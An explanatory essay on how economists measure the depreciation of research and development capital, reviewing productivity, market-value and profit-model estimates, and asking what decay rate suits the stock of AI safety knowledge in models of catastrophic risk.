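# Depreciation rates of research and development capital as a guide to how fast AI safety knowledge loses value

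## Knowledge as a capital stock that loses value

Research capital is an estimate of the useful knowledge that a firm, industry or country holds because of its past spending on research and development. Economists calculate it much as they would a stock of machinery, by adding each year's spending and subtracting the share of the old stock that has lost its value. That yearly share is the depreciation rate. Economists have been trying to measure it since the 1970s, mostly for private firms, because they need it to calculate the return on research.

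Some recent models of AI catastrophe include a similar stock. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan 2026) treats safety research as building up knowledge that lowers the danger from every AI model developed afterwards. This knowledge covers methods for giving AI systems the goals their developers intend, for seeing what goes on inside them, and for testing them. Anyone who builds such a model must choose how fast the stock decays, and leaving decay out sets the rate to zero. The most readily available rates are for business research, and the most familiar is 15 percent a year. Whether a modeller should use that rate for safety knowledge depends on what the economists were measuring and how well they measured it.

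### The arithmetic

Almost every study of the returns to research builds the stock with the same formula, the perpetual inventory equation, according to the survey by Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen (2009), *Measuring the Returns to R&D*:

K(t) = (1 − δ) K(t−1) + R(t)

K(t) is research capital in year t, R(t) is that year's inflation-adjusted research spending, and δ is the depreciation rate. If δ is 15 percent, a firm that spends 100 once has 85 of research capital left after one year, about 72 after two and 61 after three.

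The equation needs a starting value for the stock, since spending records never go back to the beginning. Suppose spending has grown for a long time at a steady rate g. The stock then also grows at g, so each year's spending must cover depreciation and growth: R = (g + δ)K, or K = R/(g + δ). Economists therefore estimate the starting stock by dividing the first recorded year's spending by g + δ. For g they use the later growth of the firm's research spending, the growth of its output, or a round figure such as 3 or 5 percent.

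A half-life, the time it takes the stock to lose half its value, is often easier to picture than an annual depreciation rate. If the annual rate is δ, the half-life in years is ln 2 divided by −ln(1 − δ).

| Depreciation rate per year | Half-life | Share left after ten years | Stock supported by spending of 100 a year, growing at 5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 13.5 years | 60 percent | 1,000 |
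| 15 percent | 4.3 years | 20 percent | 500 |
| 25 percent | 2.4 years | 6 percent | 333 |

The equation is crude in ways that matter later. It counts research as useful in the year of the spending, although projects take time to finish and their results take more time to reach a market, a delay economists call the gestation lag. Zvi Griliches, the Harvard economist who did most to establish this way of measuring research, expected the private payoff to peak three to five years after the spending (Griliches (1979), in *Issues in Assessing the Contribution of Research and Development to Productivity Growth*). The equation also assumes that the tenth million spent adds as much knowledge as the first, regardless of what the firm already knew. Some economists have written models in which new research builds on the existing stock. Griliches (1998), in *R&D and Productivity*, remarked that it is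 no longer clear what a separate depreciation term is for in such models.

The stock of research capital is a sum of costs. A firm can learn what a used lathe is worth by selling it, but it can seldom sell the results of its research, so nobody observes the value that the depreciation rate δ is supposed to reduce. For this reason, Griliches described research capital as fundamentally a measure of input.

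### Losing value without wearing out

As Griliches put it, "Knowledge is not like refrigerators." A formula works as well on its thousandth use as on its first. But its contribution to somebody's income or welfare does decline, and this can happen in four largely unrelated ways.

When a better product or process appears, what a firm knew about making the earlier one is no longer worth much. Knowledge also loses value when the need for it shrinks. Griliches gives the example of making carbon copies of documents. The know-how still exists, but it now serves a far smaller industry, so it is worth less to society as well as to any firm. Economists call both kinds of loss obsolescence.

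Imitation reduces what a firm earns from its research without making the knowledge less useful. The firm earns more while rivals cannot do the same thing, but employees change jobs, competitors take products apart, and the knowledge eventually leaks. More people then use it, and the firm that paid for it can no longer charge extra for it.

The expiry of legal protection has the same result on a fixed date. When a patent lapses, other firms may use the invention and the former owner's income from it drops, although the invention itself is unchanged.

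The last of the four is forgetting, the only one in which the knowledge itself is lost. Griliches's example is shipbuilding, where skills became hard to recover as the industry shrank, because people retired or died, nobody practised the work, and some of it was forgotten. In his account, forgetting is the smaller part of what economists record as depreciation. Most of it is lost rents, the extra profits a firm earns while it has something its rivals lack.

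### Whose loss it is

The private return to research is what the firm that paid for it earns, while the social return is what everyone gains, including rivals and later researchers. Obsolescence and forgetting can reduce both. Imitation and patent expiry reduce the private return but may raise the social return.

An example that Griliches devised to show what price statistics miss also makes this point. Imagine a more sensitive colour film that costs $1 a roll to produce. An inventor with a watertight patent would sell 5,000 rolls at a price well above cost. If anyone may make the film freely, the price falls to $1 and buyers take 10,000 rolls. A study of the inventor's accounts would find that the research had become worthless at the moment when its use doubled. (The example leaves out incentives. An inventor who expects to lose the market that quickly may never do the research.)

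The private return to research can also exceed the social return. If a firm's research doubles its revenue purely by taking customers from a rival, society gains little or nothing.

Apparent obsolescence can also reflect duplicated research. Griliches considers a firm that spends about half of what the research behind an existing product cost, and brings out a version only 10 percent better. The firm may find this worthwhile because the new version captures most of the income that the old one earned. If the original stock of knowledge was 100, the firm has spent another 50, but useful knowledge has risen only to 110. An accountant for society could count just 10 of the new 50 as an addition, or could add all 50 and write off 40 of the old stock. Both methods give a total of 110, but the second makes social knowledge appear to depreciate heavily, although nobody knows less than before and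 much of the new spending went on redoing old work.

Measured depreciation also depends on prices. In computers, where firms had little power over prices, newer machines pushed prices down while quantities held up. Griliches argued that statisticians who correct properly for quality would find that the industry's research capital had lost little of its productive value. Makers of patented drugs, by contrast, tended to keep their prices up as substitutes arrived and let their sales shrink. The industry as a whole was making about as much medicine as before with the same resources, but the original firm's productivity would appear to have fallen and its research capital to have depreciated. Griliches thought the drug case was the more common one in the data because most firm-level studies observe revenue, not physical output.

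This suggests that knowledge loses value more slowly for society than for firms. In 1979 Griliches expected social rates to be below private ones, but said the real problem was the lack of information about how large either might be. Bronwyn Hall, an economist at Berkeley, raised the point again for national accounts, which aim to cover a whole economy. In the slides *Returns to R&D and the depreciation problem*, Hall quotes a description of depreciation that includes leakage to competitors and the end of legal protection, both losses to the owner, and asks whether the rate for the whole economy should be lower. She adds that product development dates quickly, but the knowledge a firm gains from it accumulates and may keep much of its social value, and even some private value, after the product is gone.

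### Where the 15 percent came from

The customary depreciation rate of 15 percent has a weaker origin than its wide use would suggest. Griliches's 1979 discussion of how to measure research capital does not give that figure. He wrote that private research capital loses value "probably at a rather high rate", cited some scattered evidence from Ariel Pakes and Mark Schankerman, and supposed that little of a firm's research would remain private after ten years or so. If anything, that last remark suggests a rate above 15 percent, because at 15 percent about a fifth of the stock would remain after a decade.

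The 15 percent rate appears five years later in Griliches and Mairesse (1984), *Productivity and R&D at the Firm Level*. They used data on 133 large American companies from 1966 to 1977 to relate each company's sales to its workforce, plant and research capital. They had hoped to estimate how quickly the effect of research fades, but the data "did not prove to be informative enough", so they chose a constant 15 percent as "one of the better and most sensible looking measures" among those they had tried.

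In an appendix, Griliches and Mairesse tested how much the choice of depreciation rate mattered by rebuilding the stock with rates of zero and 30 percent. For each version, they estimated the elasticity of sales to research capital, which is the percentage rise in sales that goes with a 1 percent rise in the stock. Using all the differences among companies and years, and assuming constant returns to scale, they got 0.059 with no depreciation, 0.073 at 15 percent and 0.079 at 30 percent. The mean squared error, which measures how badly the equation fits, was 0.098, 0.097 and 0.096, so the highest rate fitted slightly better than the others. When they looked only at changes within each company over time, zero depreciation fitted slightly better, with an error of 0.0202 compared with 0.0204 for the other two rates. These differences in fit are too small and inconsistent to determine the right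 rate.

Griliches and Mairesse also tried a version that did not force the effect of research to fade by a fixed percentage a year. The result did not look much like the perpetual inventory equation. Research from the most recent two years had a strong effect, but research three or four years old had a weight of about 0.22, where a 15 percent rate implies 0.57. The weight then stayed near 0.2 for research as much as eleven years old. They took this and their other trials as some tenuous evidence of a rapid early decline. If the pattern is real, a single rate is too slow for the first few years and too fast later.

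The convention lasted partly because it seldom did any harm. Hall and colleagues report that later researchers who varied the rate between about 8 and 25 percent found little change in the estimated effect of research on output, and that most then kept Griliches's figure. The steady-state formula above explains why. These studies work with logarithms, and log K = log R − log(g + δ). If a firm's research grows at a fairly constant rate, changing δ shifts log K by a constant. The part of the equation that allows for permanent differences between firms absorbs that constant, so the estimated elasticity hardly changes. Researchers estimating an elasticity therefore have little need to worry about δ, but their results are not evidence that δ is 15 percent.

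The depreciation rate, δ, does matter for measuring what research earns. The net return is the gross return minus δ, so a gross return of 25 percent leaves 10 percent if δ is 15 percent and nothing if δ is 25 percent. The gross return itself also depends on δ, through the size of the stock. Hall (2007), in an earlier paper also called *Measuring the Returns to R&D*, argued on these grounds that depreciation is the central unsolved problem in the field. She gave two reasons why it is hard to solve. A firm's research spending changes little from year to year, which makes it nearly impossible to tell which year's research produced the income. The rate also varies with what the firm does, what its competitors do and how public science progresses.

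Li and Hall (2016), in *Depreciation of Business R&D Capital*, attribute the view that depreciation is the central problem to an essay that Griliches first presented in 1996. But the essay treats depreciation as one problem among many, including the difficulty of telling whether research causes growth or growth pays for research, and of measuring what firms learn from each other. Griliches did write that obsolescence depends on the activity of others and is unlikely to proceed at a constant rate, and that there was still no convincing model of it. By then, researchers were already in the habit of using a 15 percent depreciation rate. Li and Hall name studies from 1984 to 2010 that took it as their benchmark, and the statistical agencies that count research as investment have had to settle on rates as well.

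### The same idea in a model of catastrophe

A hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe arrives, given that it has not happened yet. In its simplest form, the equation that Gan uses to connect the hazard to safety research is:

hazard = base hazard × e^(−S)

S is the stock of safety knowledge, and the base hazard is the danger that would exist if S were zero. Each addition of ln 2 (about 0.69) to S halves the hazard. In Gan's illustrative scenario, the most capable AI system needs an S of about 4.05, enough to divide its hazard by about 57, to come under a proposed ceiling on risk.

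Research raises S and any decay lowers it, just as with K. The base hazard can also rise because AI systems become more capable, but this is separate from decay in S. If S keeps all its value, it still divides the larger hazard by the same factor as before.

Because S is in the exponent, the same decay rate raises the hazard by a much larger percentage where people rely on a large stock of knowledge. If S shrinks by 15 percent in a year without new research, a fall from 0.69 to 0.59 raises the hazard by 11 percent, while a fall from 4.05 to 3.44 raises it by 84 percent. A modeller who means "15 percent less protection" should therefore not write it as a 15 percent fall in S.

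The units also differ. Business research capital is accumulated spending, and economists estimate its depreciation from sales, profits or share prices. Gan measures S by the protection it provides, and acknowledges that nobody has measured how much protection a given amount of safety research yields. In the scenario, a month of research at the usual level of effort removes 8.3 percent of all later hazard, a figure Gan fitted to the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Adding a decay rate from business research would therefore combine an estimate based on private income with one based on judged risk.

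How fast safety knowledge loses value affects when to do safety research. In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026), early knowledge has an advantage because it protects against more of the danger still to come. Under that paper's baseline assumptions, a laboratory that takes computing power from its customers for safety research should use a disproportionate share of it early. This advantage shrinks as the knowledge decays faster.

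At the highest depreciation rate, δ = 1, the perpetual inventory equation reduces to K(t) = R(t). Nothing carries over, so spending protects only in the year it is made. Economists have used this case too, though without describing it as decay. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reproduces a formula by Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell in which the hazard depends on how much society consumes and on the fraction of output it holds back from consumption to reduce the risk. Holding back more lowers the hazard in the same period but leaves no stock for the next one. Gan's basic equation for S has no decay term, so published models of catastrophe already include depreciation rates of both zero and 100 percent.

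## Estimates from productivity and stock-market value

Economists have tried to replace the conventional 15 percent depreciation rate with a measured one, mainly by studying the output and share prices of companies that do research. Both kinds of data suggest that companies benefit from research, but neither shows clearly how quickly the benefit fades. Hall applied both methods to the same American manufacturers and estimated a depreciation rate of about minus 6 percent a year from output and 27.5 percent from share prices.

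### Research capital as an input

A production function is an equation that relates output to the inputs that produce it. Most studies of research use a standard version, the Cobb-Douglas function, and add research capital to the usual inputs:

Y = A × L^α × C^β × K^γ

Y is output, L is labour, C is plant and equipment, K is research capital, and A is everything else that affects productivity. The exponents are elasticities of output, and γ is the one for research capital. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so an economist with data on enough firms can estimate the exponents by regression.

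In company data, output nearly always means sales, so the exponent γ combines the effect of research on how much a firm produces with its effect on the prices the firm can charge. Hall considers this acceptable for measuring private returns, since both effects affect the firm's revenue, but warns against treating the result as a measure of social benefit.

Calculating the capital stock K requires a value for the depreciation rate δ. Prucha, in *Estimation of a Variable Rate of Depreciation*, suggests this is one reason so few economists have tried to estimate the rate. Trying different values of δ doesn't help much, because when spending grows steadily, a change in δ changes only the intercept of the regression.

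Distinguishing a depreciation rate (δ) of 15 percent from one of 30 percent requires data on firms whose research spending changed sharply. Five years after stopping all research, a firm would have 44 percent of its research capital left if δ is 15 percent, but only 17 percent if δ is 30 percent, and its sales should reflect the difference. Few firms change their spending this much. In Hall's data, the variance of growth in research spending within firms was only about 4 percent of the variance in its level. One year's spending had a correlation of 0.99 with the next year's, and earlier years added no further information. She writes that under these conditions it is futile to add a second measure of research to the equation to separate old spending from new.

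The estimated return to research does depend on δ, however. The gross return is the extra output from one more unit of research capital, or γ × Y/K. For example, a firm might have an elasticity of 0.08, spend 4 percent of its output on research, and increase that spending by 5 percent a year. Its research capital is then R/(g + δ), or 0.04/(0.05 + δ) as a share of output.

| Assumed depreciation rate | Research capital as a share of output | Gross return | Net return |
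|---|---|---|---|
| 0 percent | 80 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 15 percent | 20 percent | 40 percent | 25 percent |
| 30 percent | 11 percent | 70 percent | 40 percent |

The regression is the same in every row. Faster depreciation raises the net return here because the same output comes from a smaller stock. Each unit of research capital must therefore be more productive, and this gain exceeds the extra depreciation. In general, if s is the share of output spent on research, the net return equals (γ/s)g + (γ/s − 1)δ. When γ equals s, the net return is g, whatever the depreciation rate.

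Some earlier researchers related output growth directly to research spending as a share of output, instead of building a stock. This amounts to assuming that δ is zero. In the example, they would report a return of 10 percent, when the true gross return at 15 percent depreciation is 40 percent. Hall calculates that this method understates the gross return by a factor of 2.5 to 5 when research grows at 4 to 10 percent a year. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen think the method may be tolerable for a whole economy but not for single firms, which do much of their research to replace knowledge that has lost its value.

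An economist who already knew the net return could use the same algebra to calculate δ from the estimated elasticity. All the estimates that follow depend on some assumption about what firms need to earn, how they choose their inputs or how research enters production.

### Adding assumptions about how firms produce

Nadiri and Prucha (1993), in *Estimation of the Depreciation Rate of Physical and R&D Capital*, estimated the depreciation rate δ as part of a model of manufacturers' demand for labour and materials. That demand depends on how much capital a firm has. Applying a trial value of δ to past research spending gives a series for the research capital stock K, which helps predict the demand. The estimated δ is the value that, together with the model's other parameters, predicts demand most closely. The method needs only records of gross investment, not a capital stock calculated in advance.

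One estimate for American manufacturing as a whole between 1960 and 1988 put depreciation at 12 percent a year for research capital and 5.9 percent for physical capital. At 12 percent, research loses half its value in about 5.4 years. The estimate depends on the accuracy of a model of demand, which requires an assumption about the prices that firms expected in later years. Mead's 2007 review for the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, *R&D Depreciation Rates in the 2007 R&D Satellite Account*, found it unclear how much error that assumption introduces.

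Jeffrey Bernstein and Theofanis Mamuneas (2006), in *R&D depreciation, stocks, user costs and productivity growth*, also had to make assumptions about expected prices, but got much higher rates. Using data on American industries from 1954 to 2000, they estimated depreciation at 18 percent for chemicals, 21 percent for transport equipment, 26 percent for non-electrical machinery and 29 percent for electrical products. They put gross returns at 25, 27, 31 and 34 percent respectively, which leaves net returns of 5 to 7 percent after depreciation.

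That agreement is not an independent check on the depreciation rates. According to Mamuneas's seminar abstract for the same work, the returns follow from the estimated user cost, which is the cost of holding a unit of capital for a year. User cost includes depreciation, so an industry with a high depreciation rate automatically gets a high gross return.

In *Depreciation Estimation, R&D Capital Stock, and North American Manufacturing Productivity Growth*, Bernstein and Mamuneas found depreciation rates of 25 percent for manufacturing as a whole in the United States and 24 percent in Canada. Mead doubted these rates because they came from industry data but were notably higher than most estimates from company data. Industry rates should be lower than company rates, because knowledge that leaks from one company to another in the same industry stays in that industry.

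Huang and Diewert (2011), in *Estimation of R&D depreciation rates*, treated research capital as something that shifts the firm's production function, rather than as one more input beside labour and plant. Their reason was that a machine does a certain amount of work and wears out doing it, while a formula changes what all the firm's machines and workers can do. Schreyer and Zinni (2018), in *Productivity Measurement, R&D Assets and Mark-ups in OECD Countries*, likewise describe research as akin to technical change because it affects how the other inputs work as a whole. Huang and Diewert also allowed firms to charge more than their costs, which is important because firms often do research to gain that power.

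Mead found this the most intellectually appealing of the production models, but its results were erratic. A 2007 draft, using data from 1953 to 2001, gave the rates in the right-hand column below. The middle column has Bernstein and Mamuneas's estimates.

| Industry | Research as an input | Research as a shift in technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | 18 percent | 1 percent |
| Non-electrical machinery | 26 percent | 3 percent |
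| Electrical products | 29 percent | 14 percent |
| Transport equipment | 21 percent | 27 percent |
| All manufacturing | 25 percent | 29 percent |

Chemical research has a half-life of about three and a half years at a depreciation rate of 18 percent and 69 years at 1 percent. In the technology-shift model, the rate for all manufacturing is also higher than the rate for any of the four industries, although these are among the most knowledge-intensive parts of manufacturing. Mead reported that the model fitted some industries badly and sometimes could not determine their depreciation rates. The model's design probably contributed to this, because it uses both research capital and a time trend to represent technical progress, and a steadily growing stock looks very much like a time trend.

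### Working backwards from firms' choices

Hall gave up trying to estimate δ directly and instead inferred it by assuming that firms had chosen their research spending sensibly. Her main sample has 16,750 annual observations of publicly traded American manufacturers from 1974 to 2003, which she divided into six five-year panels. The median firm had sales of $300 million in 1996 dollars and 2,500 employees. She calculated each firm's research capital using the usual 15 percent depreciation rate, intending to correct it afterwards.

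A firm that minimizes its costs will spend on plant and on research capital in proportion to what each contributes to output. In symbols, γ/β = (cost of K × K)/(cost of C × C). Each cost is the annual cost of holding a dollar's worth of that capital, mainly the return investors require plus depreciation. Hall set the required return at the interest rate on US Treasury bills plus 5 percentage points, and assumed that plant depreciates by 10 percent a year. With γ and β taken from the production function, the cost of research capital was the only unknown.

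She first had to correct for double counting. Research spending goes largely on scientists' pay, equipment and materials, which are already in the firm's figures for labour, plant and purchases, so the separate contribution of research looks too small. After a rough correction, the elasticity for research capital was about 26 percent of the elasticity for plant over the whole period. The median firm's research capital was worth about 27 percent of its plant. A dollar of research capital therefore cost about as much to hold as a dollar of plant, 19.7 percent a year.

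It would be natural to subtract the required return from 19.7 percent and call the remainder depreciation. But the 19.7 percent depends on a stock built with δ at 15 percent. If the true rate is different, the stock is wrong as well. Leaving out changes in the relative price of research, the implied cost is:

implied cost = (r + δ)(g + 0.15) / [(g + δ)(1 + r)]

Here r is the required return and g is the growth rate of research spending. A higher δ makes research capital more expensive to hold, which raises the first bracket in the numerator. It also means the firm has less research capital than the stock calculated at 15 percent depreciation, which raises the first bracket in the denominator. If r equals g, the two effects cancel and δ drops out. Hall notes that growth and the interest rate were close for much of her data.

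Her median estimate for the whole period was minus 6 percent, and the rate was negative in every five-year panel. The formula's sensitivity to the implied cost is a good reason not to conclude that research became more valuable with age. With a required return of 11 percent and research growing at 6 percent, an implied cost of 25 percent gives a depreciation rate of 10 percent. An implied cost of 21 percent gives 39 percent, and one of 10 percent gives minus 17 percent. Only costs between about 19 and 35 percent give a positive depreciation rate. A modest error in the estimated contribution of research, or a firm that has not yet reached the level of research it wants, can easily make the estimate negative.

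### What investors pay for past research

A company's share price depends on the profits investors expect, so it may contain information about how long past research will keep paying. Griliches introduced a method for extracting it in 1981, treating a company as a bundle of assets. Some companies have a lot of research capital relative to plant and others have little. By comparing their market values, an economist can estimate what investors pay for each kind of asset. In simplified form:

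log(V/C) = constant + log(1 + b × K/C)

V is the company's market value, and b is what investors pay for a dollar of measured research capital relative to a dollar of plant and other tangible assets. Hall calculated research capital using a 15 percent depreciation rate and estimated b at 0.50 for the whole period. Investors might have been paying half price for research capital, or the firms might have had only about half as much of it as the 15 percent rate implied. The regression cannot distinguish these explanations, and research capital has no second-hand market where its price could be checked.

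Hall chose between them by assuming equilibrium. If investors valued a dollar of research capital at less than a dollar of plant, firms would do less research until the two were equal. On this assumption b would be close to 1 if the stock were right, and any shortfall shows that research capital has depreciated faster than 15 percent. The correction is:

b = [(1 − δ)/(1 − 0.10)] × [(g + 0.15)/(g + δ)]

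The first fraction adjusts for timing, since investors value the firm at the end of the year, after that year's depreciation of both research capital and plant. The second scales the stock down to its true size. With b at 0.503 and research growing at 5.9 percent, δ is 27.5 percent. Without the timing adjustment, the same b would give about 36 percent.

The estimate also depends on the regression method. Hall preferred the version above, but ordinary least squares on a common approximation of the equation gave a b of only 0.30 and a depreciation rate of 41 percent. An earlier draft, Hall (2006), *R&D, Productivity, and Market Value*, gave a range of 20 to 50 percent across periods, which the final paper narrowed to 20 to 40 percent.

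The main weakness is the equilibrium assumption, under which anything that makes investors pay less for research counts as depreciation. For example, they may see research as riskier than plant. Errors in measuring research capital can also bias b downwards. Hall says her rates may be too high for both reasons. The cost of replacing a stock of knowledge is also unclear, because a firm can spread its own knowledge over more output for almost nothing, while a rival may have to buy a licence or invent around a patent.

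Share prices also react to surprises in research spending. Hall split each firm's current research spending into a part predictable from its history and an unexpected part. Investors valued an unexpected dollar about eight times as highly as a dollar already in the stock of research capital. They were probably responding to the firm's prospects, since firms tend to raise their research budgets when their prospects improve, and a dollar of research is unlikely to buy eight times as much knowledge just because it was unexpected.

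### Comparing the two answers

| Period | Depreciation from output | Depreciation from market value |
|---|---|---|
| 1974–1978 | −11.1 percent | 25.4 percent |
| 1979–1983 | −1.4 percent | 23.6 percent |
| 1984–1988 | −9.7 percent | 34.5 percent |
| 1989–1993 | −6.5 percent | 34.5 percent |
| 1994–1998 | −7.8 percent | 26.2 percent |
| 1999–2003 | −4.1 percent | 17.9 percent |
| All years | −6.0 percent | 27.5 percent |

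The standard errors for the whole period are 0.4 percentage points for the output estimate and 1.2 for the market estimate, so chance cannot explain the gap. The gap must come from the assumptions or from how Hall measured the inputs.

Her main explanation is that firms need time to expand their research, whereas both methods assume that they already have the amount of research capital they want. In the 1970s and early 1980s, research was contributing little to current sales, yet firms kept investing in it, perhaps because they expected it to pay better later. Under the output method, this implies that research capital was cheap to hold, so the estimated depreciation rate is negative. Investors seem to have shared the firms' optimism, because they valued existing research fairly highly. If hiring and organising researchers is slow and costly, firms could not have expanded fast enough to close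 the gap between the productivity of research and its market value.

From 1984 to 1993, by contrast, the implied cost of research capital was around 20 percent and its market value fell. Research may have been going out of date faster, or investors may have required a higher return from it. The two are hard to separate because either one raises the cost of holding research capital. In the late 1990s, research's contribution to output rose again and the market value of research capital recovered. Hall suggests that the required return had gone up or that firms still could not expand research quickly enough.

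Hall also considers simpler errors. Plant may lose more than 10 percent of its value each year, which would raise the implied cost of research capital too, but in her view this would not close the gap between the two costs. The price indexes for research and equipment may also be wrong. Her method is inconsistent as well, because she treats each firm's depreciation rate as constant when correcting the stocks, yet finds that the typical rate changes considerably from one period to the next.

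The estimates for separate industries suggest that the market-value method measures real differences in depreciation. Over the whole period, it gives 15 percent for drugs and medical instruments, 19 percent for chemicals, 31 percent for computers and scientific instruments, and 36 percent for electrical equipment. Drugs stay on the market for a long time and patents protect them well, so one would expect a low private rate. The rate for computer research reached almost 49 percent in the mid-1980s, as the personal computer pushed older manufacturers out of business, and fell to 20 percent by 1999–2003.

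Many of the industry figures for shorter periods are hard to believe. The rate for electrical equipment is 88 percent in 1989–1993. The rate for metals and machinery exceeds 100 percent in 1974–1978, when the estimated market value of research capital was negative. Hall links the high rates for metals and machinery in the 1980s to leveraged buyouts and the decline of older heavy industry. Shareholders lost money in that decline, but a fall in the market value of a steelmaker's research does not show that the research had become less useful to companies still making steel.

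Mead excluded both sets of Hall's draft industry rates from the evidence for the US accounts because the output rates seemed unreasonably low and the market rates unreasonably high. Hall concluded that private depreciation is probably faster and more variable than the usual 15 percent. That conclusion rests on the market values, since the output data do not support any positive rate. It is reasonable as a statement about what shareholders lose, but a modeller who used 27.5 percent for safety knowledge would also be including the effects of investors' risk aversion, competition and three decades of changing stock-market conditions.

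Li and Hall later criticised both methods for assuming that firms on average earn the return they expected, and replaced them with a forward-looking model of profits. Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen objected more broadly that the return to research is not a "scientific constant".

### More recent estimates

*Measuring Intangible Capital with Market Prices* (Ewens, Peters and Wang, 2025) uses the prices that buyers pay for whole companies rather than share prices. Accounting rules keep the knowledge a company has created itself off its balance sheet, so the accounts understate what it owns. An acquisition price helps to estimate the missing amount and, unlike a share price, is what somebody actually paid for the whole business. But the buyer gets the company's organisation along with its research, and an economist must separate their values before estimating how fast the research depreciates. Companies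 that attract buyers may also differ from those that don't.

Chinloy, Jiang and John (2020), in *Investment, depreciation and obsolescence of R&D*, estimated depreciation rates that vary over time and studied how research investment responds to them, to interest rates and to prices. Their average for the American economy from 1978 to 2014 was 30.4 percent a year, close to the 27.5 percent Hall estimated from market values. The two studies agree less well on individual industries. Chinloy, Jiang and John put software at 31.5 percent, semiconductors at 42 percent and pharmaceuticals at 41 percent. Hall put drugs at 15 percent, the lowest rate of any industry in that study, apparently because of the length of drug patents. The studies cover different years and define the industry differently, but those differences hardly seem enough to explain the gap.

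## Industry rates from profit models, surveys and national accounts

A statistical agency that counts research as investment has to choose a depreciation rate, even when the evidence is weak. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, published its first experimental figures for research capital in 1994 and has counted research as investment in GDP since 2013. It now uses a model of profits to set its depreciation rates for some research-intensive industries.

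Accounting researchers had already tried to infer depreciation from profits. Baruch Lev and Theodore Sougiannis studied 825 American firms from 1975 to 1991, using operating income to measure what research earned. Mead lists their average rate as 15 percent a year, ranging from 11 percent for chemicals to 20 percent for scientific instruments. Ballester, Garcia-Ayuso and Livnat later studied 652 firms and estimated a rate of 12 percent. Both rates are close to the conventional one, but Mead doubted the method because Lev and Sougiannis had to assume how the depreciation of research relates to the earnings that research generates, and because operating income may be a poor measure of those earnings.

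### How the profit model works

The Bureau's model comes from Wendy Li, one of its economists, and Hall. Li and Hall describe a firm deciding how much to spend on research this year, R. The research earns nothing during a gestation lag of d years. It then adds to the firm's profit by some fraction of sales, I(R), and that fraction shrinks by the depreciation rate δ every year. Capital costs r a year, so later profits count for less. The firm chooses R to maximize:

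−R + Σ q(t+j+d) × I(R) × (1 − δ)^j / (1 + r)^(j+d)

The sum runs over j = 0, 1, 2 and so on, and q(t) is sales in year t. If sales grow at a steady rate g, the sum reduces to:

I(R) × q(t) × (1 + g)^d / [(1 + r)^(d−1) × (r + δ − g + gδ)]

For example, suppose some research would add $1 million a year to profit at today's level of sales. With a two-year lag, a cost of capital of 8.9 percent and sales growing at 5 percent, that research is worth $5.2 million today if δ is 15 percent, but $2.9 million if δ is 30 percent. A firm that expects faster depreciation will therefore spend less on research.

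Li and Hall also assume diminishing returns:

I(R) = M × (1 − e^(−R/θ))

M is the most that research can add to profit, as a share of sales. The parameter θ is the amount of research spending that gets a firm 63 percent of this maximum. Spending twice as much gets it 86 percent. Li and Hall let θ grow as fast as the industry's research spending, so a firm must spend more each year to get the same gain.

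The firm should keep spending until the last dollar brings in exactly one dollar of discounted profit:

(M/θ) × e^(−R/θ) × q(t) × (1 + g)^d / [(1 + r)^(d−1) × (r + δ − g + gδ)] = 1

Li and Hall took sales and research spending from US government data for 1987 to 2007 and calculated the growth rates. They set the lag at two years and both r and M at 8.9 percent, the average return on all assets of American non-financial corporations. They then chose the remaining values, δ and the starting value of θ, to fit the equation as closely as possible over the 21 years.

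Unlike Hall's two earlier methods, this one needs no stock of research capital, so it doesn't start from an assumed depreciation rate of 15 percent. But it depends on the assumed profits. In effect, the response of research spending to sales determines θ, and the average level of spending then determines δ. The method therefore gives a high depreciation rate to an industry that spends less than the assumed profits would justify, even if the industry spends little for other reasons, such as risk, a shortage of researchers or poor profits.

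### The ten industry rates

The first two columns of numbers below are Li and Hall's main estimates. The other two come from checks in the same paper.

| Industry | Depreciation rate | Standard error | Rate in sensitivity test | Rate with instrumental variables |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computers and peripheral equipment | 36.3% | 3.8 | 24.0% | 27.8% |
| Software | 30.8% | 0.5 | 40.0% | 33.5% |
| Pharmaceuticals | 11.2% | 4.8 | 16.9% | 14.5% |
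| Semiconductors | 22.6% | 3.7 | 28.4% | 31.3% |
| Aerospace | 33.9% | 6.5 | 19.9% | 26.3% |
| Communication equipment | 19.2% | 3.3 | 16.8% | 23.9% |
| Computer system design | 48.9% | 7.9 | 26.4% | 25.1% |
| Motor vehicles | 73.3% | 2.9 | 27.7% | 33.1% |
| Measuring, medical and control instruments | 32.9% | 7.4 | 15.8% | 23.2% |
| Scientific research services | 29.5% | 2.6 | 21.5% | 32.0% |

Some of the main estimates make sense. Pharmaceuticals have the lowest rate, which Li and Hall attribute to the long-term nature of drug research, effective patents and other barriers to new competitors. Their estimate is close to the 15 percent Hall derived from share prices but far below the 41 percent they say Warusawitharana estimated from market values in 2010. The rate is much higher than for traditional drug companies in scientific research services, where biotechnology firms do about two-thirds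 of the research and where, Li and Hall note, innovation was faster. Computer makers increasingly assembled standard parts from a few global suppliers, so their products became more like commodities and had shorter lives.

Li and Hall ran the sensitivity test to see whether the gestation lag matters. The column shown uses the same two-year lag, 8.9 percent return and fitting method as the main estimates, so it should give the same rates. Instead, the rate for motor vehicles falls from 73.3 to 27.7 percent and the rate for instruments from 32.9 to 15.8 percent, and pharmaceuticals no longer have the lowest rate. Li and Hall don't explain the differences, many of which are several times the standard errors.

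The last column addresses the problem that a boom can raise sales and research budgets together, which would distort the estimated relationship between them. Li and Hall repeated the estimation using earlier years' values as instruments, meaning variables that should be unrelated to the current year's shocks. The rates then vary much less across industries, from 14.5 to 33.5 percent. However, the standard errors are mostly larger, and the instruments fail a statistical test in some industries, including motor vehicles and software.

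Twenty-eight of the 30 rates in the table are above the conventional 15 percent, so the finding that business research usually depreciates faster than the convention holds in all three columns. The finding still depends on the assumed profits, which are 8.9 percent in every column.

### How the assumed profit affects the rate

If car makers' research depreciates at 73.3 percent a year, they would wait two years for it to become useful, and it would then lose half its value in about six months. This is hard to believe, because car makers sell the same model for years.

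Li and Hall tested the effect of the profit assumption by lowering the assumed return from 8.9 to 1 percent for the two industries where 8.9 percent looked least realistic. The American car industry had negative returns during the period, and a Commerce Department report put profit margins in aerospace at around 1 percent. The depreciation rate fell from 73.3 to 11.9 percent for motor vehicles and from 33.9 to 6.3 percent for aerospace. This change alone raised the half-life of car research from six months to about five and a half years.

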